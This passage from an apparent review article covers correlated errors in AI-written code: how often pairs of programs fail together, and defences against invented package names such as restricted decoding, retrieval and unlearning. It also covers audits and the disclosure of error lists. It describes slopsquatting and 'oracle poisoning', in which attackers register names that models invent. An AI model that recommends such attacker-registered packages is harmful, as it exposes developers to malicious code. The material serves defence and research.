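Repeated samples also tend to fail on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* used ten ordinary tests per problem and compared the number of failures each pair of programs shared with the number expected by chance. If two programs fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of $T$ tests independently, they should share $F_iF_j/T$ failures on average, so two programs that each fail two of ten tests should share 0.4. The study measured the excess in standard deviations. In this example, one shared failure scores 1.1 and two score 3, the highest score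 possible with ten tests. The average score in the study was 2.04.

Majority voting among five programs raised the average reliability score only from 0.88 to 0.91. Groups of five from a single model scored 0.94, even though voting gave them a smaller share of the gain possible if programs failed independently. Strong models probably supplied more of these groups, and if so, using a better model helped more than mixing models. The researchers also inspected faults by hand and found that programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying mistake.

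In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) report larger gains from a different arrangement. They collected programs written by 14 models for three contest problems, along with human solutions submitted before language models were common. They paired the programs and counted a failure only when both failed on the same input. For one problem, among programs that failed on an average of one input in 10,000, pairing two human programs made failure 168 times rarer, pairing two model-written programs about 3,300 times rarer, and pairing one of each about 6,300 times rarer. If the paired programs had failed independently, failure would have been 10,000 times rarer.

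On another problem, at an average failure rate of one in 100,000, the improvement was 119 times for model-written pairs, 212 times for human-written pairs and 407 times for mixed pairs, which again did best. If the failures had been independent, the improvement would have been 100,000 times.

These ratios can be high even when every flawed program has the same flaw. Suppose 99% of programs are perfect and the other 1% all fail on the same 1% of inputs. A randomly chosen program then fails on one input in 10,000. A pair fails only if both programs are flawed, which makes failure 100 times rarer because the second program is usually perfect. Sampling a second program therefore helps against a rare flaw, but would barely help against one that a model writes nearly every time.

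The commercial models shared a mistake on one of the contest problems. Their programs had a failure rate above 20% on 98 of the 99 tests, although most human-written programs had no such trouble. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models misread the required output format. For this problem, pairing two model-written programs made failure only about 1.15 times rarer at any temperature. For the other two problems, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 increased this factor to 3.5 and 4.7, but also produced more unusable programs. In one case, the number of usable programs fell from 3,723 to 1,964.

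The evidence that using different programming languages helps is mixed. Almeida and colleagues found a very large benefit from pairing model-written C++ and Java programs on one problem, but they warn that such estimates are unreliable when few flawed programs remain. In the study of 224 problems, voting among programs in different languages achieved 44% of the possible gain, compared with 37% for programs in the same language.

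These results all concern wrong answers, but a program can give the right answers and still be insecure. The nearest evidence on security is from Kordonsky and colleagues, who found that most kinds of flaw appeared in only one of five rewordings of a request. Asking again may therefore remove a particular flaw but may also introduce another. If everyone asks again, about the same share of programs will still have the model's most common flaw.

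### When rerunning can help

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study mathematically when repeated training runs on the same data can avoid shared errors. They consider a developer who wants to train *k* yes-or-no classifiers from one dataset, such as a loan-approval classifier for each of *k* banks. Every classifier should be accurate, and the chance that all of them get the same applicant wrong should be small. If a single training run gets an applicant wrong with probability *q*, *k* runs on separate datasets will all get that applicant wrong with probability $q^k$. Cohen and colleagues ask how close a developer with only one dataset can come to this probability.

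Whether retraining helps depends on the cause of the error. If the dataset contains nobody like a particular applicant, every classifier trained on it may reject that applicant, and training again on the same data will not help. If one person in 10,000 belongs to such a group, a dataset of 10,000 people has a 37% chance of missing the group completely, and a dataset of 50,000 has a 0.7% chance. Cohen and colleagues prove that in cases like this the developer needs more data.

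Other errors come from random choices during training. Rerunning helps with these if the training method is "replicable", which means that its answer depends little on which dataset it happened to receive. More precisely, the researchers fix the random choices and train on two datasets from the same population. The two resulting classifiers must agree about a given applicant with probability at least 1−*ρ*. For most datasets, a share of at least 1−√*ρ*, the chance that all *k* classifiers are wrong about that applicant is then at most

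$$(2q+\sqrt{\rho})^k$$

The proof requires *q* to be below one half. If *q* is 0.1 and *ρ* is 0.01, the bound for five classifiers is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. Five separate datasets would reduce the figure to 0.001%. A stable method produces varied errors because the data hardly affect its answer. Most errors must therefore come from the random choices, which differ from run to run.

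Replicable methods need a lot of data. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a developer who doesn't need replicability for another reason would usually do better to collect *k* times as much data and divide it among the classifiers.

The theory covers yes-or-no classifiers with no attacker and leaves models that share pretrained parts for future work. Its distinction between the two causes still helps explain the results for language models. Sampling again can remove a mistake that a model makes only on some draws, but it can't supply information missing from the training data. It is also unlikely to correct a wrong package name that every company's model has learned from the same tutorials.

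### Keeping invented package names out

A package name is easier to check than a whole program because a registry lists every name that exists. In *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use such a list while the model is writing a Python installation command. Their software blocks any token that could not lead to a listed name. If the list contained only "numpy" and "numba", for example, the model could continue from "num" only toward one of those two names, and could stop only when the name was complete.

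The researchers tested this on five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model), using a list of 706,618 names. The share of invented names, which had ranged from 3.3% to 8.4% across the models, fell to zero for all five. Responses took 0.06 to 0.58 seconds longer on average. Scores on a standard coding test did not change, which was expected because the software acts only on installation commands.

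The guarantee is narrow because Liu and colleagues monitored only one form of installation command in chat answers, and did not cover files that list a project's packages or agents at work. They also measured whether a package name was valid, not whether the package suited the task. A model prevented from writing an invented name may choose a real package that does something else.

Retrieval is easier to add but less reliable. Software searches the registry for packages that match the request and puts their names and descriptions into the prompt. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, which tested eight small open models, retrieval cut the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. For JavaScript, it raised the share by an average of 12.7 percentage points across the eight models, seven of which did worse. The researchers suspect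 a problem with the search index or its settings. Asking a model to review its own answer reduced the overall rate from 29.7% to 25.6%, no better than always choosing the most likely token.

The same study gave the models 4,000 requests to use packages that did not exist. The rate for Mistral 7B, which had invented the fewest names in ordinary use, rose by an average of 47.8 points. Retrieval and self-review were the most effective remedies against these requests, while methods that only changed how the model chose its tokens were unreliable. A method without access to a registry can't detect that the package named in the prompt doesn't exist.

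Developers can also train a model to invent fewer package names. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) had a model answer requests and looked up every package it named. They then trained the model to make the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what it already wrote. When a request stopped producing invented names, the model rewrote the request and training continued on the new version. With six rounds of rewriting, the rate of invented names on unseen requests fell to 3.9%, compared with 12.7% when training used only the original wording.

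In the main test, this "unlearning" cut invented names from 21.2% to 2.6% in one model and from 27.8% to 6.1% in a larger one. The larger model's average coding score fell by about four points. The 40 unseen requests were rewordings of the 20 used in training, so the results show that the repair still works when requests are reworded, but not that it works on new subjects.

| Remedy | Model or models | Invented before | Invented after | Effect on coding score |
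|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting names to a list | Five open models, 7–8 billion parameters | 3.3–8.4% | 0% | None |
| Retrieval, Python only | Eight open models, 1–8 billion | 24.7% | 11.5% | Not tested |
| Unlearning | DeepSeek-Coder, 7 billion | 21.2% | 2.6% | 67.0 to 68.6 |
| Unlearning | DeepSeek-Coder V2 Lite, 16 billion | 27.8% | 6.1% | 77.4 to 73.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion | 16.1% | 2.7% | 72.6 to 45.7 |

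The rows are not directly comparable, because each study used its own requests and Spracklen and colleagues deliberately chose ones that led models to invent many packages. All the models in the table are also small. Without any of these remedies, the leading models Churilov tested invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they named, so they have less room to improve.

### When the invented name becomes real

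All these methods treat a name as correct if the registry lists it, so they stop working once an attacker registers the name. Restricted decoding then allows it, and retrieval may recommend it if the attacker has written a suitable description. Unlearning can make the problem worse by training the model to suggest the attacker's package more often. Churilov calls this "oracle poisoning". Someone registered about 1% of the invented names in that study within six months.

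An older list is safer against slopsquatting but less useful to someone who needs a recent package. Liu and colleagues recommend updating the list regularly so that models can suggest new packages, but each update also brings in any invented names that somebody has registered since the last one. A list made before Churilov's experiment in April 2026 would have excluded all 25 names that people registered over the following months, while one made in November would have included most of them.

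A waiting period applies the same idea at installation. A company can set its tools to refuse any package published within, say, the past two weeks, which gives security firms and registries time to find malicious ones. An attacker can get around this by registering a name early and keeping the package harmless until the wait is over, unless the rule also covers new versions of existing packages. The wait also delays urgent security fixes, so the company needs a way to make exceptions.

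An approved list is stricter. The company's staff choose the packages that developers and agents may install, and the tools block everything else. Installing a package with an invented name then fails, even if an attacker has registered that name. But someone has to review each package and its dependencies, and an approved package can become dangerous later if an attacker takes over its maintainer's account.

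Registries can protect people who do none of this. PyPI already refuses names on a prohibited list and treats some variant spellings as the same name. Churilov sent PyPI's security team an early list of names that all five models had invented, and the team replied that these rules left 41 of them open to registration. npm protects users in a similar way by reserving prefixes and holding names that once carried malware.

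A registry could also block the remaining names. This would protect users of every model, including old models that nobody will retrain. But the names that models invent are plausible, so a legitimate developer may want to use one of them.

### Testing a model for repeated errors

An audit is meant to find recurring errors before an attacker does. It needs many requests, since even an error that many users encounter may be rare in any one sample. Each name shared by all five of Churilov's models came up about once per 8,000 requests. An audit with 10,000 requests would miss a given name of that frequency 29% of the time, while one with 40,000 would miss it less than 1% of the time.

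An audit needs to repeat the same request, to see whether two people who ask the same thing will get the same mistake, and also vary it, to see how widely the mistake occurs. Kordonsky and colleagues recognized this and measured the persistence of mistakes separately across rewordings and across types of application. Churilov adds that auditors should test several companies' models and report the errors common to all of them, because testing one model can't show which errors are shared.

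Invented package names are hard to count accurately. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper started with 3,445 names that appeared to be invented. On closer inspection, 696 were stray fragments of text, 231 broke the registries' naming rules and 54 came from correct code that imported a real package under another name. Another 161 belonged to packages that already existed when the model named them, and 21 remained unclear. That left 2,282, so about a third of the original names had not been shown to be invented.

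Outsiders may also be unsure which model they are testing. Churilov requested DeepSeek V3.2, but the service's responses in the same period were labeled with a different version. A provider knows which version it is running and can repeat the audit before each release.

Auditors need both old and new requests to compare versions fairly. The old requests show whether known errors remain, but a newer model may have seen them in training. A repair can also work only on the cases used to develop it. KataGo's developers blocked each known attack, and researchers then found another that worked. An audit after a repair should therefore also search for new errors.

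### Finding the errors already in use

Correcting the model doesn't remove its earlier mistakes from people's programs, so the next step is to search for them. This is easy when the mistake is a fixed piece of text. Eriksen traced one invented package name through 237 repositories, and Irregular found likely model-written passwords on GitHub by searching for typical fragments. A company could search its private code in the same way for known invented names, or for signing keys that models reuse.

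Many security flaws have no such text. One program may forget to check a user's permissions in a function called "get order" and another in one called "load invoice", with no line of code in common. Static analysis can find some of these flaws, but it also raises false alarms, as the manual check in Kordonsky's study showed. An audit can show which findings to examine first, especially if the owner knows which model wrote the program.

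### Publishing the list

People need to know what errors a model makes to search their code for them. But publishing a list of those errors also saves attackers the work of discovering them.

Secrecy gives limited protection, because anyone can cheaply question the same models. But a ready-made list would still help an attacker with less money, skill or patience. The accidental release of Churilov's list is only weak evidence against this worry, because only a large rise in registrations would have been noticeable.

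Whether a researcher should publish a predictable error depends on who can fix it. Two registries can block an invented package name for everybody, so the researcher can tell them privately and never publish it. But thousands of websites would need a list of predictable passwords to refuse them. Debian's developers faced a similar problem in 2008 and published their weak keys because the owners had to find and replace them.

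Private disclosure can fail for ordinary reasons. Churilov found no suitable way to report names to npm. Its security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support site redirected them to a program that pays for reports of flaws, which did not suit academic research. Churilov also took almost three months to notice that the list had been uploaded by accident. Deleting the folder in August left copies in the project's history and in an open archive. Churilov removed or restricted those in November, but another user's copy is still online.

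Churilov's latest version prints no invented name that an outsider could register, because its examples all use prefixes that belong to somebody else. The public files contain code and totals, which let other scientists check the method. To check individual names, they must request the models' full responses, which are available only to researchers whose identity Churilov has verified. Earlier versions printed 18 names from the shared list, and 13 of these are still among the 104 that all five models invented.

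### Who can apply each remedy

Model providers control how their hosted models choose tokens and what they learn, so restricted decoding and unlearning are mostly up to them. A company that runs an open model on its own computers can do both itself. Providers can also train agents to search before naming a repository and to call a secure generator when they need a password. Providers are well placed to audit each version before release, although they may be reluctant to publish embarrassing results.

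Only registries can stop an attacker from registering a name that models invent. They depend on researchers and providers to report these names, so they need a working address for reports. They also have to decide when a legitimate developer may register a blocked name.

Developers can use approved lists and waiting periods without anyone else's cooperation. They also have to replace the passwords, packages and insecure code that models have already given them, because outsiders usually can't search a company's private code. A small business whose website came from a model may have no programmer to do this.
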